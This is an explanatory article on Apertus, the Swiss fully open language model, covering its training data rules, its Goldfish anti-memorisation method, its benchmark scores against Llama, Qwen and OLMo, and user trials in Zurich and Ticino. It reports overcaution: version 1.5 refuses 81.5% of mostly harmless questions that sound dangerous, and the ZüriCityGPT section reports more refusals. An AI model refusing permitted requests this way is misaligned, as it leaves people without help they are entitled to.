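# Apertus, the fully open Swiss language model: benchmark results, reception and criticism

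## What is Apertus, and what was it built to do?

Apertus, Latin for "open", is a family of large language models, the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three Swiss public institutions built it and released it for free: the technical universities EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They work together as the Swiss AI Initiative. They released version 1.0 on 2 September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project. Several other Swiss universities contribute, and the telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner.

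Apertus was trained on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on version 1.0, describes Alps as one of the ten most powerful machines in the world, with 10,752 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The larger Apertus model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them for several months.

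### How the team made it

Apertus is a language model that comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the very long calculation that makes up a language model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and 4,096 tokens are about 3,000 words.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The team pretrained Apertus 1.0 on 15 trillion tokens. This produced a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. In post-training, the team turned it into an instruct model by training it on about four million example exchanges, then tuning it towards the better of several possible answers. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed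 sets of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model.

The pretraining data for Apertus covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. In FineWeb-2, the web collection that supplied most of the non-English text, the forty largest languages account for about 97.6% of the documents, and some 1,770 others make up the remaining 2.4%. Apertus had only a little text to learn from in most of these smaller languages, so their inclusion does not mean it is fluent in them. Post-training covered 149 languages, including more than 46,000 examples in the six main written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has roughly 60,000 speakers.

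The team assembled a collection of Swiss court rulings, parliamentary records and Romansh texts, but left it out of the pretraining of version 1.0 to keep that stage neutral.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

People use "open" to mean different things in AI. Hernández-Cano and colleagues sort the models they compare into fully open and open-weight. A third category, closed models, is the least open.

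| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through the company's app or paid interface | The models behind ChatGPT |
| Open-weight | The finished parameters (the "weights") to download, without the training data or full code | Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and training recipe | Apertus, OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), EuroLLM (a European research consortium), K2 (the LLM360 project) |

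This K2 is not Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A hospital could run either Llama or Apertus on its own servers, and no patient data would leave the building. Having the weights is enough to be independent of a provider. Full openness also lets people look up what the model learned from, check the makers' statements about it, and repeat or change the training. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026), the technical report on version 1.5, adds values to the list of things a fully open project should publish. For Apertus, these are in a charter, which the team used to steer answers on controversial topics.

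Apertus is not open in every respect, though. The team used five Llama and Qwen models to produce candidate answers for the last stage of version 1.0's post-training, and outsiders cannot inspect the data those models were trained on. Users must also accept an acceptable-use policy and share an email address and username before they can download version 1.5.

### The rules on data

The team trained Apertus only on openly available data. Program code had to have a permissive licence. Post-training data had to have a licence that allows redistribution and commercial use, which ruled out material from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The team kept ordinary web pages unless the owner had objected, so "openly available" does not mean that the owner agreed.

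Website owners can object through robots.txt, a file that lists which automated crawlers may not collect a site's pages. Developers who respect the file usually apply the version in force on the day of the crawl, but the Apertus team applied it retroactively. It took the million largest English and the million largest non-English web domains in its sources, fetched each reachable site's robots.txt as of January 2025, and checked whether it blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. If it did, the team deleted the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013. For example, if a newspaper began blocking GPTBot in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

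The team kept text from sites where it found no robots.txt, and an owner who objected in February 2025 was too late for version 1.0. Keeping sites without a robots.txt on file made a large difference to the image data for version 1.5. Xu and colleagues calculated that excluding those sites would discard roughly 96% of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with their pictures. They chose to remove only the known objectors, which discarded about 2%.

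To remove personal data, software searched for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and IBAN bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. The list does not include names, phone numbers or home addresses. For deletion requests, the team updates its filters and releases new weights, but this does not change copies that users have already downloaded. Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model card for the smaller model, advises users to download a fresh copy every six months.

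The project has become more careful in how it describes this. As late as June 2026, its website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, had the heading "Compliant at Scale" and presented the model as built to meet the EU AI Act. The newer front page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, has the heading "Responsible at Scale" instead and does not mention the Act. The team knowingly accepted some loss of performance from following the rules.

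### The Goldfish objective

Language models can recite passages from their training data, which creates copyright and sometimes privacy problems. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy that works during pretraining, and the Apertus team adopted it.

In normal pretraining, a model given the sentence *The miller sold his grey horse on Friday* predicts every word from the words before it, and every prediction counts towards the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. If "horse" is left out of the loss, the word is still in the input when the model predicts "on", so the model learns from a normal sentence. But it is never trained to produce "horse" after "The miller sold his grey". If someone later types those words, the model has to rely on its general knowledge of English and may well produce "donkey" or "coat" instead, after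 which the text drifts away from the original.

In symbols, each token *i* gets a switch *G* that is either 1 (counts) or 0 (left out), and the loss is the average over the tokens that count:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \,\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The gaps must fall in the same places each time a passage appears. If they were chosen at random each time, the model would eventually learn every word from one copy or another. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to leave out a token based on the tokens just before it, so the same preceding tokens always lead to the same choice. Apertus uses the preceding 50 tokens and leaves out 2% of all tokens, so a sentence as short as the miller's would usually have no gap.

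Hans and colleagues use a toy calculation to estimate how much leaving out tokens during training reduces verbatim recitation. A model that gets each memorised token right 99.9% of the time will recite a 256-token passage perfectly in 77% of attempts. If training leaves out every third token and the model guesses those correctly 95% of the time, the figure drops to 1%. Apertus leaves out only one token in fifty. The same formula then gives about 60%, which is not much protection. If the model guesses the missing tokens correctly only half the time, the figure is about 2%. The lighter setting therefore depends on the gaps falling on words that are hard to guess, and tests are needed to show whether it works.

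The tests are mostly encouraging. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), four members of the Apertus team compared Goldfish models with ordinary ones. They trained both on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and measured how closely the models could reproduce the text that followed a given excerpt, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus itself by including Gutenberg passages in its training data up to 128 times. Both sizes of the model scored around 0.18, about the same as on books that weren't in their training data.

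The method fails on near-duplicates. Even different line breaks change the preceding text, which moves the gaps, so one copy supplies the words that another leaves out. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the US Constitution and the Bible. Nobody holds copyright in those, but popular song lyrics also circulate in many slightly different versions and could presumably leak the same way. Hans and colleagues found that attacks designed to detect whether a text was in the training data still worked despite the method, with slightly lower accuracy.

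### Two different promises

In 2025, Hernández-Cano and colleagues presented Apertus mainly as a compliant basis for further development and invited others to "inspect, stress test, and build on these models". They warned that it could invent facts or produce toxic text, and that nobody should deploy it without extensive adaptation and further testing. In the CSCS (2026) announcement of version 1.5, Schlag said that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and that its purpose was trustworthy AI that organisations could build on.

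Some launch coverage presented Apertus as a competitor to ChatGPT. On launch day, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service published *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* (Allen, 2025), with a summary line about a model that "aims to compete in a crowded field". The Decoder's launch article, *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model*, also introduced Apertus as an alternative to commercial systems like ChatGPT, but explained a paragraph later that the goal was not to compete with the budgets of the leading AI firms.

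Apertus is a language model, while ChatGPT is a finished product with an app, search and safety filters built around a model. People who want a model to build on will ask whether the licence is safe, whether the training data is documented and whether the model adapts well to a particular job, while those who want a ChatGPT alternative will judge it by its answers to their questions. Much of the later dispute comes from people judging Apertus as a ChatGPT alternative when its makers had offered it as a foundation to build on.

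The makers sometimes described Apertus less modestly. Their 2025 technical report called it the leading fully open model of the day and described a vision of "world-class LLMs for global use". A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026) asked in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* whether it had lived up to the hype.

### What version 1.5 added

For Apertus 1.5, the team continued pretraining from the 1.0 checkpoints, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B, and then redid the post-training. They kept the same Goldfish loss settings.

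The model now accepts images and audio as well as text, though it still answers only in text. Separate software first converts images and audio into tokens. A 512-by-512-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens, and a minute of speech becomes 2,400. The context window, the amount of material the model can take into account at once, grew fourfold to 262,144 tokens, or roughly 190,000 English words.

The model also has a thinking mode, off by default, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team trained it to follow instructions more reliably and to make better use of outside tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. According to Swiss AI, the model cannot yet use tools while thinking mode is on. A month earlier, the team had released Apertus Mini, sixteen compact models for weaker hardware.

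Xu and colleagues report that they gave the 70B model only half the additional training they had planned, to free computing resources for the next Apertus pretraining project. In the July 2026 announcement, the three institutions promised regular updates over the coming years but set no date for a version 2.0.

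## How does Apertus score against Llama, Qwen, OLMo and other open models?

Apertus does well against other fully open models in languages other than English, and its small version follows instructions better than open-weight models of similar size. Apertus is far behind the best open-weight models, including some with fewer than half its parameters, in factual knowledge, mathematics and programming. Most of the scores below come from the Apertus team, which tested its own models and the others with the same software.

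### Version 1.0 and Llama 3

People often described version 1.0 as on par with Llama 3, Meta's open-weight family from 2024. The base models are on par in tests of general language, such as picking the sensible ending to a short description. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report an average of 67.5% for Apertus 70B and 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B on six such tests. But large models score only slightly higher than small ones on these tests. Apertus 8B, with about a ninth of the parameters of Apertus 70B, averages 65.8%.

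Tests of factual knowledge separate them much better. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to medicine, the 70B base model scored 65.2%, against 75.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 83.3% for Qwen2.5 72B. The gap was just as visible in the instruct models, which are the ones people talk to:

| Test (all values in %) | Apertus 1.0 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
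|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs, ten tries) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| INCLUDE (exam questions in 44 languages) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |

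Weak post-training explains only part of this. On MMLU, Apertus was 18 points behind Qwen as a base model and 17 behind as an instruct model, so post-training did not widen that gap. The gap with Llama grew from 11 points to 18. The small model had a better claim to be on par, because the 8B base model averaged 56.9% on factual tests, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B with 53.2%. But as an instruct model, it too fell well behind on MMLU, with 60.9% against 72.4%.

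These results do not support the general claim, in the introduction to the team's 2025 report, that Apertus was the leading fully open model. OLMo 2 32B, which is less than half the size of Apertus 70B, has a higher average in six of the seven groups of tests. Its widest lead is in reasoning and instruction following, 75.1% to 61.8%. Apertus scores higher only in cultural knowledge, 61.5% to 58.1%. Even SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, beats Apertus 70B in mathematics and code, 58.5% to 54.4%.

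The claim is better supported on multilingual tests. On XCOPA, which tests everyday cause and effect in several languages, the 70B base model scored 69.8%, the highest in a comparison that included open-weight models. The abstract describes Apertus as approaching the best fully open models on multilingual tests, a weaker claim than the introduction's. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues kept the abstract's weaker wording in *Apertus*, the peer-reviewed version of July 2026.

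### How to read the scores

A model's score on a test can vary widely with the scoring method. For the programming test HumanEval, the team first counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked, which gave the 1.0 70B model 73.0%. With one attempt per problem, it gets 46.6%. Version 1.5 gets 70.3% with one attempt, an improvement of about 24 points, but comparing that score with the earlier 73.0% would suggest a slight decline. On IFEval, the 1.0 model's score fell from 75.2% in the first report, which used a lenient method that ignores extra opening lines and formatting marks, to 65.1% in the second, which used a strict one.

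Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the test software determines the model's answer. It can have the model write an answer and then look for the chosen letter, or it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option. Comparing probabilities works well for base models but seems to understate the ability of some heavily post-trained ones. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test scored this way, Google's Gemma 3 27B got 54.9% and Apertus 8B Instruct got 74.6%, though Gemma was far ahead on nearly every test that required a written answer.

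Xu and colleagues report that the 8B model of Apertus 1.5 beats all the others on AGIEval, a collection of admission and professional exams, with 45.4% against 39.0% for Qwen3.5 9B. Yet the base version of that Qwen model scored 58.0%, and the Apertus base model 37.2%. Qwen is unlikely to have lost a third of its exam knowledge in post-training, so the lead probably comes from the scoring.

Developers who test their own models can also choose the tests and settings that suit them. To guard against this, the Apertus team published its test code and dropped any benchmark on which it could not reproduce other developers' published scores. *Technical reports*, a course page that compares model documentation, also provides a small cross-check from a rival: the makers of EuroLLM measured Apertus 70B at 67.9% on MMLU, between the Apertus team's own figures for the base and instruct models.

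### Version 1.5

Xu and colleagues published the scores for version 1.5 in October 2026, three months after the models came out. The tables below show a selection, with thinking mode off in every row except the last. The OLMo and K2 figures in that row come from separate reasoning versions of those models.

| Test (%) | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
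| MMLU | 60.6 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 83.7 |
| IFEval (strict) | 68.4 | 87.1 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 19.7 | 35.3 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| MATH | 19.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 71.4 |
| HumanEval (one try) | 41.4 | 68.8 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.9 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 26.6 | 57.6 |
| Global-MMLU (15 languages) | 55.5 | 59.4 | 46.4 | 56.9 | 74.6 |
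| SwitzerlandQA | 63.1 | 64.6 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 67.9 |
| AIME 25, thinking on | – | 23.8 | 69.1 | – | – |

| Test (%) | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| IFEval (strict) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| IFBench | 20.7 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 41.3 | 45.3 | 50.3 |
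| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval (one try) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| AIME 25, thinking on | – | 21.7 | 78.8 | 74.6 | – | – | – |

The 8B model does best at following instructions. It beats every other model in its class, including Qwen3.5 9B, on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It also leads on Multi-IF, which spreads such instructions over several turns and languages, with 83.7% against Qwen's 80.0%. Its lead on IFBench is only one point. The 70B model does about as well as Qwen3.5 27B on IFEval but scores only 25.7% on IFBench, ten points below the 8B model, so its skill may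 not extend far beyond familiar kinds of instruction.

Apertus 8B scores 27.2% on GPQA, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. OLMo scores higher than Apertus in mathematics and code at both sizes. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B score higher than Apertus 70B on every test in the table and need less than half the memory.

K2-V2, a fully open model the same size as Apertus 70B, scores higher in knowledge, mathematics, science and even SwitzerlandQA, the Apertus team's own test of Swiss regional knowledge. Apertus is therefore not the leading fully open model at that size. K2-V2 has a low IFEval score, but this looks like a fault in how its answers are formatted, since the model does very well on MMLU. Apertus 8B has a stronger claim to lead its size class, although OLMo 3 7B is the better choice for mathematics and code.

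Thinking mode improves Apertus's math scores but does not close the gap. It raises the 8B model from 51.2% to 71.4% on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems. On AIME 25, a hard American school math competition, the 70B model rises from 7.0% to 21.7%, while the reasoning version of OLMo 3.1 32B gets 78.8%. Xu and colleagues averaged these AIME scores over eight runs, so luck explains little of the difference.

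### What reinforcement learning changed

Hernández-Cano and colleagues attributed Apertus 1.0's weak performance in mathematics and code to its lack of reinforcement learning, which most competing models had gone through. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct attempts.

The team added this step for version 1.5 and tested the models after each stage, which makes it possible to check the explanation:

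| MATH score (%) | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, final model | 19.0 | 27.8 |
| Version 1.5 after learning from example answers | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 45.8 |
| After tuning towards preferred answers | 44.6 | 52.8 |
| After charter training (8B only) | 41.4 | – |

Reinforcement learning added 4.5 points to the 8B model and 7.8 to the 70B. The largest gain at both sizes came earlier, from the additional pretraining and the new example answers. The additional pretraining alone raised the 70B base model's GSM8K score from 54.0% to 70.7%. The lack of reinforcement learning was therefore a weakness of version 1.0, but not the main one.

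Reinforcement learning did more for instruction following, raising IFEval scores by 5.6 points for the 8B model and 7.3 for the 70B. Tuning towards preferred answers had its largest effect on chat. It raised the 70B model's score from 25.9% to 59.4% on AlpacaEval, in which another AI model judges the answers.

The team tracked 37 benchmarks while developing the post-training and held out six others to see whether the gains carried over. From the first post-training stage to the last, the 70B model gained 9.0 points on the tracked benchmarks and 3.2 on the held-out ones, while the 8B model gained 7.7 and 3.5. The two sets cover somewhat different skills, but a difference of this size suggests that part of the improvement is specific to the tracked benchmarks.

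### Languages and translation

Apertus compares best with its rivals outside English. Among fully open models of its size, the 8B model leads on INCLUDE and on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, where it scores 59.4% against 55.0% for EuroLLM 9B and 46.4% for OLMo 3 7B.

Against open-weight models, Apertus does less well on multilingual and cultural tests than Xu and colleagues suggest. They write that Qwen3.5 9B's 13-point lead in English knowledge shrinks to two or three points on these tests, but the gap averages about six points across the twelve tests in their comparison. On Global-MMLU, the closest match to the English test, Qwen's lead grows to 15 points. On SwitzerlandQA, Apertus 70B scores 69.8%, behind Llama 3.3 70B at 74.2%, even though Meta did not build Llama specifically for Switzerland.

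Romansh is the exception, with Apertus well ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. The team tested version 1.0 on translation between German and six written varieties of Romansh, using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. Apertus 70B scored 44.7 when translating into German from Rumantsch Grischun, the standardised variety, and Llama scored 35.6. Both models scored much lower when translating into Romansh. For Sursilvan, a regional variety, Apertus 70B scored 37.3 into German and 15.2 in the other direction, compared with 28.0 and 11.9 for Llama.

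The team trained version 1.5 specifically on translation into Romansh and measured the 8B model with ChrF, which compares short strings of letters instead of words. Scores rose by 10 to 16 points across the six varieties. In Rumantsch Grischun the model went from 56.0 to 65.7, while Gemma 4 31B, nearly four times its size, reached 49.3. Bilingual raters who did not know which model had produced each translation also scored it higher. They gave its German-to-Sursilvan translations 77.1 out of 100, compared with 51.8 for version 1.0 and 3.5 for EuroLLM 22B. The raters were authors and their professional contacts, but this hardly matters with differences this large.

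The progress did not extend to Swiss German. Translations into Bernese German stayed at about 35 out of 100, and those into St Gallen dialect rose only from 25.0 to 28.3. Some other languages got worse, even though the new version is better on average. The 8B model's ChrF score for translating English into Filipino fell from 60.2 to 47.5, and its scores for Tamil, Swahili, Kannada and Urdu fell by five to seven points. Its Serbian score fell from 54.9 to 8.2, perhaps because the model now writes Serbian in Latin letters while the test uses Cyrillic.

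### Images, speech, long documents and tools

Among image tasks, version 1.5 does best on documents. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned pages, the 8B model answers 84.8% correctly, compared with 69.1% for the fully open Molmo2 8B and 95.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B. The 70B model is hardly better than the 8B on image tasks because its shortened training did not cover all the image and audio data.

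In speech recognition, Apertus makes more errors than specialised models in English but fewer in some less common languages. It gets 6.6% of words wrong on clear English recordings, against 1.3% for Kimi-Audio, a 7B model from Moonshot AI. In Ukrainian, the best competitor gets 57.6% wrong and the 70B Apertus model 31.4%, which would still make a transcript hard to use.

The larger context window is also less useful than it looks. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in long texts, the 8B model scores 87.4% with about 8,000 tokens but 50.5% with 256,000, where Qwen3.5 9B scores 93.6%. The 70B model improved from 58.0% to 70.1% at choosing and calling outside tools, close to Llama 3.3 70B's 71.6%, but that test covers only single requests.

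Accuracy on short factual questions did not improve. On a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the 70B model gave a false answer 59.6% of the time, up from 54.0% for version 1.0. But both sizes became much better at recognising invented names. The 8B model now declines to answer 87.1% of questions about things that do not exist, up from 27.0%.

The later stages of post-training also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. The 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% on a set of questions that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. Harmful requests still succeeded 26.5% of the time on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 1.6% for Qwen3.5 9B.

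### Outside rankings and newer models

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, has no current score for version 1.0 of Apertus, in either the 8B or the 70B size. Its *Apertus 8B Instruct Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* attributes the missing 8B score to the lack of a public API, an online interface for programs.

Two other sites list older figures. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* ranks the 70B model 223rd, with a score of 7.7 on an "Intelligence Index", but doesn't name the tester. Opper's *Apertus 8B Instruct* gives the 8B model 4.8 on a previous version of the index. Both figures may come from version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's index, though neither site confirms this. The top score on that version at the time was 51, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

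The total is low partly because the index includes long tasks that a model must carry out with tools, such as work in a computer's command line, where Opper lists 0% for Apertus. On more ordinary tests, the outside figures are close to the team's own. Opper lists the 8B model at 22% on IFBench and 26% on the hardest part of GPQA, and Xu and colleagues measured 19.7% and 27.9% on the full versions of those tests.

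Since Apertus 1.0 came out, Google has released Gemma 4, Nvidia has released Nemotron 3.5, and Alibaba has released Qwen3.5 and then Qwen3.6. Xu and colleagues used a Qwen3.6 model to check answers in one of their training experiments, but the Qwen models in their comparison are from the older 3.5 series. They also left out the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K2, so Apertus trails the best open-weight models by more than these tables show.

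## What did people find when they used it?

Many of the first people to try Apertus in September 2025 used it as a chatbot, and the early feedback was mostly about obvious mistakes. François Pilet, a journalist who co-founded the investigative website Gotham City, mocked it on LinkedIn for describing Chillon Castle as originally a fortified village "built on a limestone rock in the middle of the lake". The castle, one of Switzerland's best-known buildings, stands at the edge of Lake Geneva. *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* (Herzog, 2025) quotes the post, in which Pilet also complained about the cost. Other users called the model "unusable" and "unable to correctly answer even the most basic questions", according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

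In *Apertus tested*, written for the German technology site heise, Christian Winkler, a professor in Nuremberg who works on automated text analysis, tried a wider range of tasks. He used only the 70B model because the 8B always gave very short answers. The 70B model's description of heise's publishing house mixed true and false statements, including a wrong founding year. It counted two e's in "strawberry", which has one. But it explained a search algorithm in excellent French and added a working program.

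The results in small languages were just as uneven. Apertus answered a Friulian sentence in Friulian, but in Ladin, a language of the Dolomites, it kept repeating the same few sentences about edible algae. It translated a paragraph into Romansh well but did not understand the Romansh for "What is your name?" Winkler suspected that the model had been trained on too little text in these languages, and concluded that it was not as good as the leading models.

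Other users reported similar breakdowns. Xu and colleagues write that complaints about version 1.0 centred on long conversations that degenerated, particularly when the user switched languages. The team's benchmarks had not measured this, so the team added an automatic count of repeated word sequences to its tests.

### Did the critics misread the project?

Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, answered the critics in an interview with the newspaper La Liberté. According to Swissinfo's summary, *Apertus critics "misunderstand" Swiss AI model*, he said many people had misinterpreted the project's main objective. Several websites had put a chat window on top of Apertus, which made it look like a Swiss ChatGPT instead of a model for others to adapt. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* (2025) also rated the claim that Apertus was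 Switzerland's ChatGPT as false.

The comparison was uneven because ChatGPT can search the web, unlike a model on its own. The makers had said in their launch announcement that practical use would require additional components, such as servers and a user interface.

But this explains few of the factual errors, because Llama and Qwen are bare models too and answer far more knowledge questions correctly. A company that adapts Apertus to a task inherits the gaps in the model's knowledge unless the company supplies the facts from another source. Cudré-Mauroux conceded that Apertus would be less accurate than large companies' models, because it is smaller and learned from less data, and that some applications might hallucinate (present invented information as fact).

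Other defenders asked for patience. Herzog quotes the French AI expert Maxime Derian, who predicted that Apertus would become useful within two to three years as new versions came out. Version 1.5 improved in many ways, but it still invents answers to short factual questions about as often as version 1.0.

### ZüriCityGPT

The longest public trial of Apertus was in ZüriCityGPT, an assistant run by the Zurich digital agency Liip that answers residents' questions from the city's official website. An embedding model converts each question into a list of numbers, which the software uses to find passages with a similar meaning. A second model, the reranker, sorts these passages by relevance. The software then puts the best ones into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer based on them.

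Since September 2025, Liip has run two versions side by side on the same documents. The main version uses OpenAI models, and the open-source version uses Apertus 70B. Liip's software scores every answer from 1 (wrong, or a refusal) to 6 (excellent), with scores above 2 considered acceptable and those above 3 good. A separate faithfulness score measures how closely the answer sticks to the supplied passages.

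Liip described its experience with version 1.0 in *Apertus after 8 months* (2026) and tested version 1.5 in a follow-up (2026). By then it had also replaced GPT-4o-mini in the main version with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The follow-up contains scores from real use and from a test in which one person put the same 20 questions to both versions:

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
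|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real use** (number of answers) | 1,466 | 287 | 3,935 | 216 |
| Acceptable | 91.5% | 87.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Good | 40.2% | 59.2% | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Faithfulness | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Same 20 questions** | | | | |
| Acceptable | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| Good | 65% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Version 1.5 gives more good answers than version 1.0. When asked for news from the zoo, version 1.0 gave a vague answer, while version 1.5 combined several documents into a detailed reply. The software had found the right documents both times. When asked whether it spoke French, version 1.0 refused to answer and version 1.5 replied in French.

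The share of acceptable answers fell, partly because version 1.5 refuses more often. When asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 named Corine Mauch, whose successor took office in May 2026. Version 1.5 replied that its documents did not contain the name. Liip's software gave the outdated name a 3 and the refusal a 2, so only the wrong answer counted as acceptable. A score could also fall without a refusal. On the rules for the city's waste dump, version 1.0 had given a detailed answer that beat GPT-4o-mini's by 6 to 3, but version 1.5 responded with a question about what kind of waste the user meant and got a 3.

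The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests. In its first report, Liip put version 1.0's share of good answers at 63% for June 2026, higher than version 1.5's 59.2%. Liip does not explain how the 63% figure fits with an average of 40.2% for January to June. In the 20-question test, one answer changes the result by five percentage points.

Faithfulness, which Liip considers the most important criterion, hardly changed. Refusals lower the score, because a refusal contains nothing for the sources to support, but they explain little of the gap with OpenAI's model. On 25 questions from real users that went to both versions, 96% of Apertus's answers were acceptable, but it scored only 0.59 for faithfulness, against 0.83 for Luna. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads Liip's generative AI projects, told Swissinfo in September 2026 that Liip had not used Apertus in client projects because "we felt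 it wasn't ready yet".

Some errors came from the software around the model. When asked for Zurich's population, version 1.0 gave a figure from 2013, and version 1.5 gave a recent figure with the wrong date. According to Liip's logs, the open-source version's embedding model ranked statistical reports from 2010 to 2013 above current pages. These long reports filled the available space, leaving no room for newer sources. The embedding model also seems to have trouble matching English questions to German documents. Apertus scored 6 when asked in German how old the city was, and 2 when asked in English.

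The main version uses a different embedding model and gives its language model 32,000 tokens of source text, compared with 16,000 for Apertus. Liip limits the amount for Apertus because Apertus tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's. This puts Apertus at a disadvantage, but it does not fully account for the low faithfulness, because a model that accurately reports an old figure from an old document is still faithful to its source.

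Liip warns against comparing Apertus directly with Luna, because Apertus is a language model and Liip regards Luna as an integrated product with undisclosed OpenAI software around the model. It calls its tests a practical report, not a scientific benchmark. The results are better evidence of how Apertus changed between versions than of how far it is behind OpenAI, though the city's website also changed in the meantime.

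### Translation in Ticino

Translation has been the most convincing use so far. Officials in Ticino, Switzerland's main Italian-speaking canton, handle confidential documents in languages including German, Romanian and Ukrainian. They may use online services such as DeepL, but must remove personal details by hand where necessary. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes a replacement that runs in the canton's own data centre. Artificialy, a local company, built it by training Apertus 8B further on translations, including some by human translators.

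In Artificialy's tests, the 8B model scored 90% before this extra training and 94% after it. The 70B model scored 92% without the extra training, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%. EPFL does not explain what the percentages measure. The published comparison also leaves out Mixtral, the French model that Artificialy's translation tool had used until then. Artificialy sells services built on Apertus, so it has an interest in good results.

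The canton planned to start with about 100 employees who translate every day. By September 2026, according to Swissinfo, it had decided to switch its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and the migration office was benefiting most. Neither EPFL nor Swissinfo reports how employees rated the translations.

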